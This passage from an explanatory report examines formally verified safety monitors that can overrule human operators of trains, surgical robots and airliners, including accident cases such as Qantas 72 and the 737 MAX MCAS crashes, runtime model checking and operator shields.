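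Flight tests provide more evidence about the third requirement than about the first. A failure to act in a dive leaves the pilot no worse off than without Auto GCAS, but pulling up when there is no danger may create one, and the system could do this in any hour of flight. Hobbs and colleagues give the airliner standard for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Fighters are a different case, but 141 hours can still establish little about rare events.

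The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop SpeAR, a tool in which engineers write requirements using sentence patterns with an exact logical meaning. SoS-VO's slides on the work, *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems*, list its application to 90 per cent of the Auto GCAS requirements. Exact wording can expose a contradiction or a gap in the requirements, but it doesn't establish that the flight software, the terrain map and the aircraft satisfy them. No published proof appears to cover Auto GCAS as the Air Force flies it. Such a proof would have to bound the errors in the map, the navigation and the aircraft's response, and assume that the pilot does not cancel the recovery halfway through.

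## Has a veto over a human operator ever been formally proved safe?

Auto GCAS has a service record but no published proof. Trains and surgical robots come closer to both. Researchers have proved that automatic brakes can stop a train in time whatever the driver does, and that a robot can keep a surgeon's tool behind a boundary however the surgeon pushes it. These theorems cover equations and control rules, but not the software that runs on a locomotive or in an operating theatre, which needs separate proofs.

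### How a train overrules its driver

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), each train receives a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. A computer on board applies the brakes if the driver is about to leave too little room to stop. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the computer decides when to act:

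1. It starts at the point where the train must have stopped or slowed down, and works backwards. From the deceleration that the emergency brake can deliver and the slope of the track, it calculates a braking curve, which shows how the train's speed would fall with distance.
2. It measures the train's speed and allows for the error in that measurement.
3. It adds the distance that the train would cover before the brakes reach full force, on the assumption that the train keeps accelerating at its present rate.
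4. The result is a point on the track beyond which ETCS will "bypass the human in charge" and apply the emergency brake.

The driver gets several chances to act first. The display shows when to start braking and then the permitted speed, and a warning sounds if the train exceeds that speed. Some trains also apply the ordinary service brake automatically, because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track.

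The "guaranteed" deceleration in the first step is a statistical guarantee. For dry rails, engineers reduce the nominal braking figure until a single emergency stop will achieve it with a chosen probability. Braking on wet rails is much harder to model, so they apply a second correction from field tests. The on-board equipment is allowed to fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours, but the agency warns that this target does not cover the brakes themselves.

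### The conditions missing from the specification

*European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) turns the informal ETCS specification into a mathematical model. In the model, a control centre issues movement authorities, and each train brakes automatically once it gets too close to the end of its authority. Until then, a train below the recommended speed may have any acceleration from full braking to full throttle, so the model covers both good and bad drivers.

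The first version was unsafe. The specification did not state how early a train must brake or which authorities the control centre may issue, and some choices allowed collisions. Platzer and Quesel used a proof tool, KeYmaera, to work out the missing conditions. The first is that a train can still obey its authority only if

v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)

where v is its speed, p its position, b its braking deceleration, e the end of the authority and d the highest speed allowed there. The second is that the automatic brake must act by the time the remaining distance, e − p, has fallen to

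(v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance the train needs to slow down. The second allows for a delay of up to ε seconds, during which the train may accelerate at its maximum rate, A. The formula gives the same 27.8 metres for the earlier example of a car approaching a wall. A train at 50 m/s (180 km/h) that can brake at 1 m/s² and accelerate at 0.5 m/s², with a delay of one second, must start braking about 1,325 metres before a stopping point.

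The third condition is that the control centre may not change an authority in a way that would require a train to brake harder than it can. Under all three conditions, Platzer and Quesel proved that a train that starts in a controllable state never breaks its authority, so no two trains collide if their authorities never overlap. They also proved that a train can reach any point on the line once the track ahead is free, which rules out a system that is safe only because nothing moves. KeYmaera found the main safety proof without human help in about four minutes.

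The theorem assumes a known braking deceleration. An extended version allows the actual acceleration to differ from the commanded one within fixed bounds, for example because of wind or friction. If the error can be as large as 0.1 m/s², the train in the example has to start braking about 1,473 metres from the stopping point, almost 150 metres earlier than with no error.

*Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) criticised the model as static and limited to a few parameters, although real trains run in a changing environment. The model also does not explicitly include slopes or air brakes, both of which can lengthen a stop considerably.

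### Slopes, curves and air brakes

A freight train's air brakes take time to reach full force because the change in air pressure has to travel along the train. Stopping distance also depends on the slope. A train that can brake at 0.4 m/s² on level track needs about 900 metres to stop from 60 miles per hour, but about 1,190 metres on a steady 1 per cent downhill slope.

Engineers often check braking algorithms by simulation. Research for the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. Such simulations can reveal failures but cannot cover every possible stop.

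*Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) proves a braking rule safe for the regulator's model of freight train motion, which includes slopes, curves, air brakes and resistance. The driver may do anything the train is capable of, as long as the train could accelerate until the controller's next decision and still stop in the remaining track. Otherwise, the controller brakes.

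The proof assumes that:

- the slope never exceeds a known maximum and changes no faster than a known rate;
- the locomotives are strong enough to hold the train still on the steepest slope;
- the force of the air brakes grows at a constant rate until it reaches its maximum;
- curves and resistance only ever slow the train down;
- the controller can revise its decision within a fixed time, typically about a second;
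- the train starts with enough room to stop.

Under these assumptions, the train never passes the end of its authority.

The exact stopping distance involves trigonometric functions, and no general procedure can settle every statement about them. Kabra and colleagues therefore used simpler formulas and proved that they never give too short a distance. The first formula assumed the steepest permitted slope everywhere and ignored the air brakes, so the train braked much earlier than necessary. Later versions accounted for the actual slope, the air brakes and resistance, so the train could brake later.

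A simulation compared the result with an existing algorithm. In it, a loaded 77-car freight train entered a dip at 60 miles per hour and had to stop within 7,910 feet.

| Controller | Where the train stopped |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety margin | 2,021 feet short |
| Existing algorithm without the margin | 9 feet too far |
| Verified controller | 332 feet short |

The performance target is to stop no more than 1,000 feet short. Kabra and colleagues tried 400 stopping points and chose this case because it was difficult, and they removed the safety margin only as an experiment. The comparison shows how much track the existing algorithm's margin can leave unused, but it does not show that the algorithm is unsafe in use.

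In another simulation, the locomotives were too weak to hold the train on a 3 per cent slope, and it rolled downhill until the air brakes took effect. This broke the second assumption, so the theorem did not apply.

### What positive train control has prevented

The US counterpart of ETCS is positive train control (PTC), which intervenes when a crew exceeds its authority or a speed limit. By 2020 it covered 57,536 route-miles, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). The law requires it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch. According to a fact sheet from the transit association APTA (2021), it does not prevent collisions at level crossings, accidents involving trespassers, or derailments caused by track or train defects.

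The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) cites the best-known official figure, the National Transportation Safety Board's calculation that PTC would have saved 300 lives and prevented more than 6,700 injuries in past accidents if it had been in place. This estimate, like the 98 per cent figure for Auto GCAS, does not measure performance in service.

Railroads do have to keep such a record. Every quarter they report how often PTC intervened and how often they can reasonably assume it prevented an accident. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), a notice that explains the requirement, gives no totals. The second count depends on a judgement about what the crew would otherwise have done.

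The same reports list cases in which PTC failed to start, cut out or malfunctioned. A theorem about braking gives no protection in those cases. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (2026) also finds that PTC can significantly disrupt railway operations when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily.

### Keeping a surgeon's tool inside a boundary

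An experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull shares control of the tool with the surgeon. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat virtual boundaries. The surgeon then holds the tool, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's hand into movement. The tool moves freely in the middle of the region, becomes harder to push near a boundary, and should stop when it reaches one.

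When the designers tested an early version on a cadaver, it slowed the tool near a boundary even if the surgeon was pulling away. They then wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the movement directed toward the boundary. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues set out to prove that rule safe in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013).

The first proof by Kouskoulas and colleagues covered only a single boundary and a robot that reacts instantly. The real robot takes up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. If the zone of resistance were 2 millimetres wide, a tool moving faster than about 11 centimetres per second could cross it before the robot reacted. They therefore changed the algorithm to predict the tool's path until the next decision and slow the tool in advance if it would cross the boundary.

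This was enough for one boundary, but the proof failed for several. The robot corrected the movement for each boundary in turn, and where two boundaries met at a sharp angle, the correction for one could push the tool through the other. Suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30 degrees, and the surgeon pushes a tool that is touching the ceiling horizontally into the corner at 10 millimetres per second. The robot makes no correction for the floor, because the push is parallel to it. The correction for the ceiling then turns the movement downwards, so the tool approaches the floor at 4.3 millimetres per second and can slip out through the corner. The designers had noticed that the calculation was irregular at sharp angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

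The repaired algorithm slows the whole movement instead of removing part of it. If the tool's predicted path is safe for one boundary, a shorter path in the same direction is safe too, so slowing the tool further for a second boundary cannot undo the correction for the first. The surgeon can still pull away from a boundary without added resistance.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that if the tool starts on the safe side of every boundary, it stays there, whatever force the surgeon applies. The theorem holds for any number of flat boundaries at any angle in three dimensions. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

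The theorem assumes that the robot responds within the stated delay and that its lower-level controls turn force into velocity as the model predicts. The model treats that conversion as a constant factor, while the real robot uses a more complicated formula. The theorem is about virtual boundaries, so if a boundary is misplaced relative to the patient, the tool could cut healthy tissue without crossing it.

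### Why these machines suit proof

A train moves along a line, so its position, speed and brake state describe most of what matters. The equations come from physics, and engineers can measure or bound the remaining quantities. The safety rule is also simple, because the train only has to stay on one side of a point. The surgical tool moves in three dimensions, but it likewise has to stay on one side of each boundary.

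Unlike an aircraft in flight, both machines can also stop. In the surgical model, the tool has no momentum, so it stops as soon as the robot sets its velocity to zero.

A different design can lose some of these advantages. *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes a robot that uses virtual springs to hold a surgeon's drill on a chosen line, while the surgeon controls the drill's movement along that line. A spring resists a sideways push but does not cancel it, so a strict guarantee would also need a limit on how hard the surgeon can push.

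### A model, an algorithm and the installed code

A proof about a model covers a mathematical description of the machine and its rules. A proof about an algorithm covers a procedure precise enough to program, but still relies on a model of the physics and usually on exact arithmetic. A proof about installed code covers the program that runs on the machine, including its rounding errors and memory use.

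| Proof | What it covers | Does it cover installed code? |
|---|---|---|
| Platzer and Quesel | A model of the ETCS protocol | No |
| Kabra and colleagues | A braking algorithm in the regulator's model of train motion | No |
| Kouskoulas and colleagues | The redesigned boundary algorithm in a model of the robot | No |

Kabra and colleagues' proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. They suggest closing this gap with VeriPhy, a tool that converts verified models into verified programs, but leave that to future work. They also cite industrial-scale verification of other parts of train control, on the Paris metro and New York's Canarsie line. Those proofs cover discrete logic, not the physics of a moving train.

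Another approach is to run the formal model itself. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) cites a field demonstration in which a formal model controlled real trains and responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. This avoids translating the model into a separate program, although the software that executes the model still has to work correctly. The paper's own work checks trackside data against rules from the ETCS specification and proves nothing about the protocol or the trains' motion. However, a wrong slope or distance in such data could make a correct braking algorithm brake too late.

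For surgical robots, too, *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes a proof closer to the code, which shows that part of a surgical software library always passes on fresh, uncorrupted data. The boundary theorem is a separate result that assumes the data is correct. Platzer and Kouskoulas told Medical Xpress (2013) that formal verification could change how regulators evaluate new devices. To cover a whole device, engineers would have to connect these proofs to each other and to evidence about its sensors and motors.

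## What happens when the monitor itself is wrong?

The theorems about trains and surgical tools assume that the monitor gets correct data and runs on a working computer. Years of airline flights have tested similar assumptions, because many airliners carry computers that limit what pilots can do. In the rare cases where one failed, official investigators usually worked out what the computers registered and how the pilots responded.

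In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. These computers also keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) compares this envelope protection to anti-lock brakes on a car. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* (2025) credits it with a 90 per cent reduction in loss-of-control incidents from one generation of airliners to the next. The figure is the manufacturer's own, and newer aircraft improved in other ways too, but it suggests how much pilots lose when the protection stops working.

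One of the main dangers is a stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle of attack. On an Airbus, once the measured angle passes a threshold called alpha protection, the stick commands the angle of attack directly. The computers hold the threshold angle when the stick is centred, and allow a higher maximum, still short of a stall, when it is fully back. This hard protection is part of "normal law", the full set of control rules. If the computers lose data they need, they fall back to "alternate law", in which a pilot can stall the aircraft.

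### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers treated false spikes in the angle of attack as real and pitched the aircraft down.

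The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first it had no effect. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The aircraft lost nearly 700 feet before the crew recovered, and a second, milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes after the first. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

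The computers had a defence against bad readings. They normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack values. If either was too far from the middle value of all three, they ignored the new data and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted whatever reading came next, so a second spike at that moment got through. The ATSB, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, called the algorithm "generally very effective" and said this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which its limitation led to a pitch-down.

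The faulty unit had not marked its data as invalid. *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72* also lists as a cause that the designers, working in the early 1990s, did not fully consider frequent spikes. They had allowed for a wrong value from a sensor, but not for wrong values repeated at this particular interval. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

### Two vanes that stopped moving

The false angle-of-attack readings on Lufthansa flight 1829 looked plausible. The Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014. According to the flight data recorder times in Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and another stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later.

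Those angles are harmless early in a climb, but the alpha-protection threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold fell until it reached the stuck readings. The computers registered an approaching stall and lowered the nose. This would normally have reduced the measured angle and ended the intervention, but the vanes couldn't move, so the measured angle stayed the same however far the nose dropped.

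A dive also adds speed, which lowers the threshold further. An operating bulletin quoted in *OEB Alpha Prot*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, warns that in the worst case even holding the stick fully back cannot stop the nose-down command. The Lufthansa crew were able to stop the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet, according to an interim report from Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015). The aircraft had lost 4,000 feet, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the stick to hold it level.

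They then asked the airline's maintenance staff for help. According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*, the staff first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which did nothing. Twelve minutes later they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 appeared to be frozen, and the crew switched off unit 2. The aircraft dropped into alternate law, and the crew no longer had to pull constantly. (A summary of the BFU's report says the crew had to deactivate two units.) About an hour of the two-hour flight remained, so the crew had probably been counteracting the protection for some 40 minutes.

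The sensor assumption failed on both flights, but different remedies would have helped. A better filter for spikes would have prevented the Qantas upset, but it would not have helped on the Lufthansa flight because the bad data there was steady.

### MCAS and the pilots it relied on

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It was not a Simplex monitor, because it had no safe set and didn't check the pilot's commands against anything. But its power over the aircraft was comparable to that of a veto, and it relied on only one sensor at a time.

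On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, this caused MCAS to start pushing the nose down soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain corrected this with the trim switches on his control column. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again. He countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. The aircraft hit the sea within 12 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

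The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut electric power to the tail trim. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed that feature because it had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

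Knowing about the switches was not always enough. After Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, its crew cut power to the electric trim as Boeing advised, but at high speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, and 157 people died.

The sensor assumption failed in both crashes, and the design made that failure far more dangerous than it had to be. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing had assumed pilots would promptly recognise and correct unwanted MCAS movements. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but without simulating the sensor fault and the accompanying alarms. Unlike a Simplex proof, Boeing's argument for MCAS required the operator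 to respond correctly within seconds.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

A monitor with good sensors and a good design can still fail if its computer corrupts the calculation. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

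*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes a pitch-down that lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pilots had little time to react, and the autopilot stayed engaged throughout. The suspected part, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), also processes the pilots' stick commands and applies the envelope protection, although no command was overruled in the usual sense during this incident.

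Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A particle that strikes a memory chip can flip a single bit of stored data. If that bit stands for 32, the number 2 becomes 34. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert sent to airlines, traces the vulnerability to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to restore the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change at publication.

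Engineers have known about flipped bits for decades, and regulators require protection against them. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety specialists, mentions error-correcting codes and storing critical data in triplicate. The contributor guesses that the developers of L104 added a function and left its data unprotected. Airbus has not published enough detail to confirm this.

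Investigators have also not established that radiation caused the JetBlue incident. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued on 8 July, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's account mentions a concern with the software design and says the investigation is ongoing. The BEA's notice says the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Passengers who are suing Airbus, JetBlue and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, cite this switchover as evidence against the solar explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The switchover and the solar explanation may be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could trigger a switchover.

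### The last 50 feet above the Hudson

The envelope protection on US Airways flight 1549 worked as designed, as far as investigators could tell. The Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese on 15 January 2009, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) examines why the aircraft hit the water as hard as it did.

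Pilots raise the nose just before landing to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare. Sullenberger pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and held it fully back for the last 50. The aircraft was flying slowly enough to be in alpha protection, which limits the angle of attack, and its nose rose less than he commanded. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* gives the angle of attack at touchdown as about 13 degrees. The NTSB put the maximum the protection would have allowed at 17.5 degrees, so some of the permitted range went unused.

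The explanation is a part of the control law that damps phugoids, slow oscillations in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. A passage quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, another pilots' forum discussion, states that this damping weakened the response to the captain's pull. By a standard approximation, one oscillation lasts π√2·V/G, where V is the speed and G the acceleration due to gravity, or about 29 seconds at the A320's 125 knots. The aircraft was descending at 750 feet per minute, so the last 50 feet took about four seconds, too short a time for the oscillation the computers were suppressing to develop.

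The failed assumption was in the specification, which did not give a soft touchdown priority over damping when the aircraft was about to hit the water. Sullenberger had no practical way to change this in four seconds. The impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin. But the same protection let him hold the stick fully back without fear of a stall, which could have dropped the aircraft onto the river much harder. The NTSB did not ask Airbus to remove the protection. It found that pilots would benefit from training on how alpha protection can weaken their stick inputs (reproduced in FAA, 2025).

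### How three sensors can outvote the truth

The usual remedy for a bad sensor is to install several and compare them. With three sensors, a computer can take the middle value, which will be reasonable as long as no more than one sensor is wrong. The following table assumes a true angle of attack of 2 degrees. The readings in the second row resemble those from the Qantas failure, and the first two readings in the last row are from the Lufthansa flight.

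| Readings of the three sensors | Average of the first two | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| 2°, 2°, 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 50°, 2°, 2° | 26° | 2° |
| 4.2°, 4.6°, 2° | 4.4° | 4.2° |

Taking the middle value of three sensor readings completely removes a spike in one of them. It does almost nothing when two sensors are stuck at similar values, and a computer that discards the reading furthest from the others will then discard the only working sensor.

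How often at least two of the three sensors fail on the same flight depends on whether they fail independently. If each sensor fails independently on one flight in 10,000, at least two fail on about three flights in 100 million. Now suppose that on one flight in a million, water freezes inside two of them at once. This shared cause is over 30 times as frequent as independent double failures, and adding more sensors of the same kind may not remove it.

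Shared causes can also make a monitor miss a real danger. In November 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people aboard. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and water had got into two of its angle-of-attack sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the water froze during the flight and the vanes stopped moving. When the crew slowed down to check the stall protection, the stuck sensors kept indicating a safe angle, so the protection did not act as they expected. A similar fault had caused the false activation on the Lufthansa flight.

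A sensor that works on a different principle helps more than another copy of the same sensor. For example, computers can estimate the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, weight and acceleration, and ice in a vane does not affect that estimate. But the estimate depends on the speed sensors, which can also freeze.

### Testing whether the model still fits

Voting compares sensors with each other. Another approach is to compare their readings with the equations used in the safety proof. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a method for this called ModelPlex. As Platzer explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), it turns the model into a test that the machine can run while it operates:

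1. Engineers prove that a model of the controller and the machine's motion is safe. The model, α*, consists of a cycle, α, that repeats any number of times.
2. They write down a logical question about one cycle: is there any run of α that leads from the previous state to the state the sensors report now?
3. A proof tool reduces this question to arithmetic on the old and new values, and proves that the arithmetic test is correct.
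4. The machine evaluates the test at every cycle and switches to a fallback if the answer is no.

As long as every test passes, the machine has behaved like some run of the verified model, and the theorem applies to what it has done. ModelPlex can also check the controller's decisions before the machine carries them out, as a Simplex monitor does. According to Platzer, ModelPlex differs from Simplex in that its monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the machine's motion as well as its commands.

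Suppose that in the model of a car, full braking slows it by between 8 and 9 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes fully for 0.1 seconds, the model predicts a new speed between 19.1 and 19.2 m/s. On the wet road from the earlier example, where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the actual speed would be 19.5 m/s. This is outside the predicted range, so the test fails and the car detects the problem after a tenth of a second.

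The car is already braking as hard as it can, and it started too late for the fallback to recover the missing distance. Gentle braking earlier in the trip would not have revealed the problem, because a car can brake at 2 m/s² as easily on a wet road as on a dry one. The test compares the model with what the machine is doing now, but the safety proof also depends on what the machine could do in an emergency.

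Sensor errors make the test even less precise. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to handle them. The test then checks whether any true state consistent with the readings would fit the model. If the car's speedometer can be wrong by 0.2 m/s either way, readings of 20 and then 19.5 could mean that the true speed fell from 20.2 to 19.3. The model allows that drop, so the test passes even though the brakes are weak. Readings 0.2 seconds apart would reveal the weak brakes. Setting the error tolerance too tight, however, makes the test fail on a healthy car.

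### What a monitor gives up when it switches itself off

Designers have to decide what the machine should do after a failed check, and they often choose to disable the monitor. When the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors and shut down for the rest of the flight if their readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises, and ensured that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the column. These priorities resemble those of Auto GCAS, whose designers ranked doing no harm above avoiding collisions with the ground.

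The danger of losing the protection depends on how likely the pilots are to need it while it is off. Suppose faults disable the protection on one flight in 10,000, and pilots need it on one flight in 100,000. If these events are independent, pilots need the missing protection on one flight in a billion. But the fault that disables the protection may also disconnect the autopilot and leave the pilots with contradictory instrument readings. If that raises their chance of needing the protection to one in 100 on such flights, they need it when it is missing on one flight in a million, a thousand times as often.

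This happened to Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009, when ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed probes over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers went into alternate law. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA's final report of 2012 describes a further self-check that made the confusion worse. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was very low, which silenced the stall warning during the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back.

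Designers can reduce this trade-off by keeping some protection after a fault. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a limit on the pitch angle, the angle of the nose above the horizon, that applies in alternate law. The limit delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back, and it can be set without an angle-of-attack reading. Airbus says 20 per cent of A320s and 0 per cent of A330s have it so far. Since 2020, Airbus has also been upgrading autopilots to keep flying after some sensor failures instead of handing control to the pilots.

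Each added protection is more software that can go wrong. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) offered airlines L104, the software version behind the 2025 recall, under the heading "Enhanced flight envelope protection availability". FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* also describes it as an update meant to protect against loss of control. When airlines went back to L103+, they removed the vulnerability but also lost the extra protection.

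## What changes when the overruled party is a human?

The safety proofs apply to a person just as they do to software, as long as the person only sends commands. But people can also switch the monitor off, use a control that it doesn't check, or drive faster because they expect it to protect them. When an airliner's monitor went wrong, the outcome depended partly on what the pilots did next.

### A proof that needs no model of the person

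"For all commands" in the safety theorem means every possible sequence of commands, including sequences that depend on what the monitor has done so far. Suppose a driver learns when the monitor in the car-and-wall example will brake, and tries to beat it by flooring the throttle just after one of its checks. This fails because the monitor already allows for full throttle until the next check. The theorem also covers a driver who slowly learns to cooperate. Engineers therefore don't have to predict how drivers will adapt, which they can't model as reliably as they can model brakes.

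An operator can make one of a proof's assumptions false, in which case the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. An operator can also make the machine slower, rougher or more tiring to use without taking it outside its limits, which affects only performance. The table sorts five kinds of human behaviour by these two effects and compares them with a learned controller, such as a neural network trained to drive.

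| What the person does | What it affects | A learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the monitor off | The assumption that the monitor is connected | Has no access to the switch unless designers provide it |
| Uses a control that the monitor does not check | The assumption that every relevant command passes through the monitor | Has only the outputs that designers connect |
| Fights the monitor until the machine oscillates | Performance, unless the person can overpower the monitor | Can oscillate too, but designers can tune it together with the monitor |
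| Misreads what the monitor is doing | Performance, unless the person then disables or bypasses it | Can make similar mistakes if it trained without the monitor |
| Takes more risk because the monitor exists | Performance, but safety depends on the assumptions more often | Can learn the same habit, but designers can retrain it |

A person, unlike a program, may turn off a monitor because the ride is unpleasant, so a performance problem can undermine the assumption that the monitor is running. *Safety with Agency* gives the example of lane-keeping systems that make a car bounce between the lane markings. They reduce lane departures, but some drivers lose confidence in them and turn them off. The X-62's bouncing at its altitude floor was also harmless in itself, but a pilot who had to put up with it every day might try to turn the monitor off. This is also why test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS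 mattered for safety.

### Offering only the safe choices

A monitor that corrects a command after the operator has given it creates a gap between what the operator asked for and what the machine did. In the earlier example of the surveillance drone, the planner went on issuing commands for a waypoint where the drone no longer was. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this gap with a preemptive shield, which acts before the operator chooses:

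1. The shield reads the current state and the latest sensor inputs.
2. It removes every command that could lead out of the winning region, the set of states from which the machine can always avoid breaking a rule.
3. The operator picks one of the remaining commands.
4. The machine carries out that command unchanged, and the shield uses it to update its record of the state.

At least one command always remains on the list, by the definition of the winning region. The shield removes only unsafe commands, so it restricts the operator as little as the rules allow. The guarantee relies on the operator being unable to send the drone a command that is not on the list.

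Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a drone whose operator plans the route one waypoint at a time. The operator may neglect a rule because they are tired, overworked or unsure how the drone will execute a command. The drone must obey six rules, including that it may fly only between connected waypoints and may not cross an adversary's path more than once in any three steps. In one situation, the drone is at waypoint 11, inside a restricted zone that it must leave within two steps. It could stay there or fly to 3, 10 or 12. Once it has used both steps, the shield disables 11 and 12, which are inside the zone, and leaves the operator with 3 and 10.

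An operator who has forgotten the rule may wonder why waypoint 12 has become unavailable. An explanatory shield explains the veto by finding an unsafe core, a set of rules that forbids the command but would no longer do so if any rule were removed. For waypoint 12, the core is the restricted-zone rule alone. Some commands break no rule immediately but allow later events to make a violation unavoidable. For these, the shield shows how that could happen. Sometimes a single sequence of events is enough, but when the events depend on the operator's next choices, the explanation is a branching diagram.

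To find the cores, the algorithm builds a shield for every non-empty subset of the rules, so each extra rule roughly doubles the work. Four rules require 15 shields, and the slowest case with four rules took about 12.5 seconds, which is acceptable before a mission. The case study demonstrates the shield in a flight simulator but includes no trial with operators, so it provides no evidence that people understand the explanations or make fewer mistakes with them. The method suits decisions that leave time to read a list, unlike those of a racing driver entering a bend, who has a fraction of a second to choose from a continuous range of steering angles.

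### Eighty-three drivers and two filters

For decisions this fast, the monitor has to correct the command as the driver gives it, and the correction can be abrupt or smooth. The team behind *Safety with Agency*, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested both kinds on 83 volunteers in a racing simulator. The volunteers drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, and tried to overtake a slower car. The team divided them into three groups with similar driving experience:

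- 29 drove with a last-moment filter, which does nothing until the car reaches the estimated edge of the safe set and then gives a fallback controller full command.
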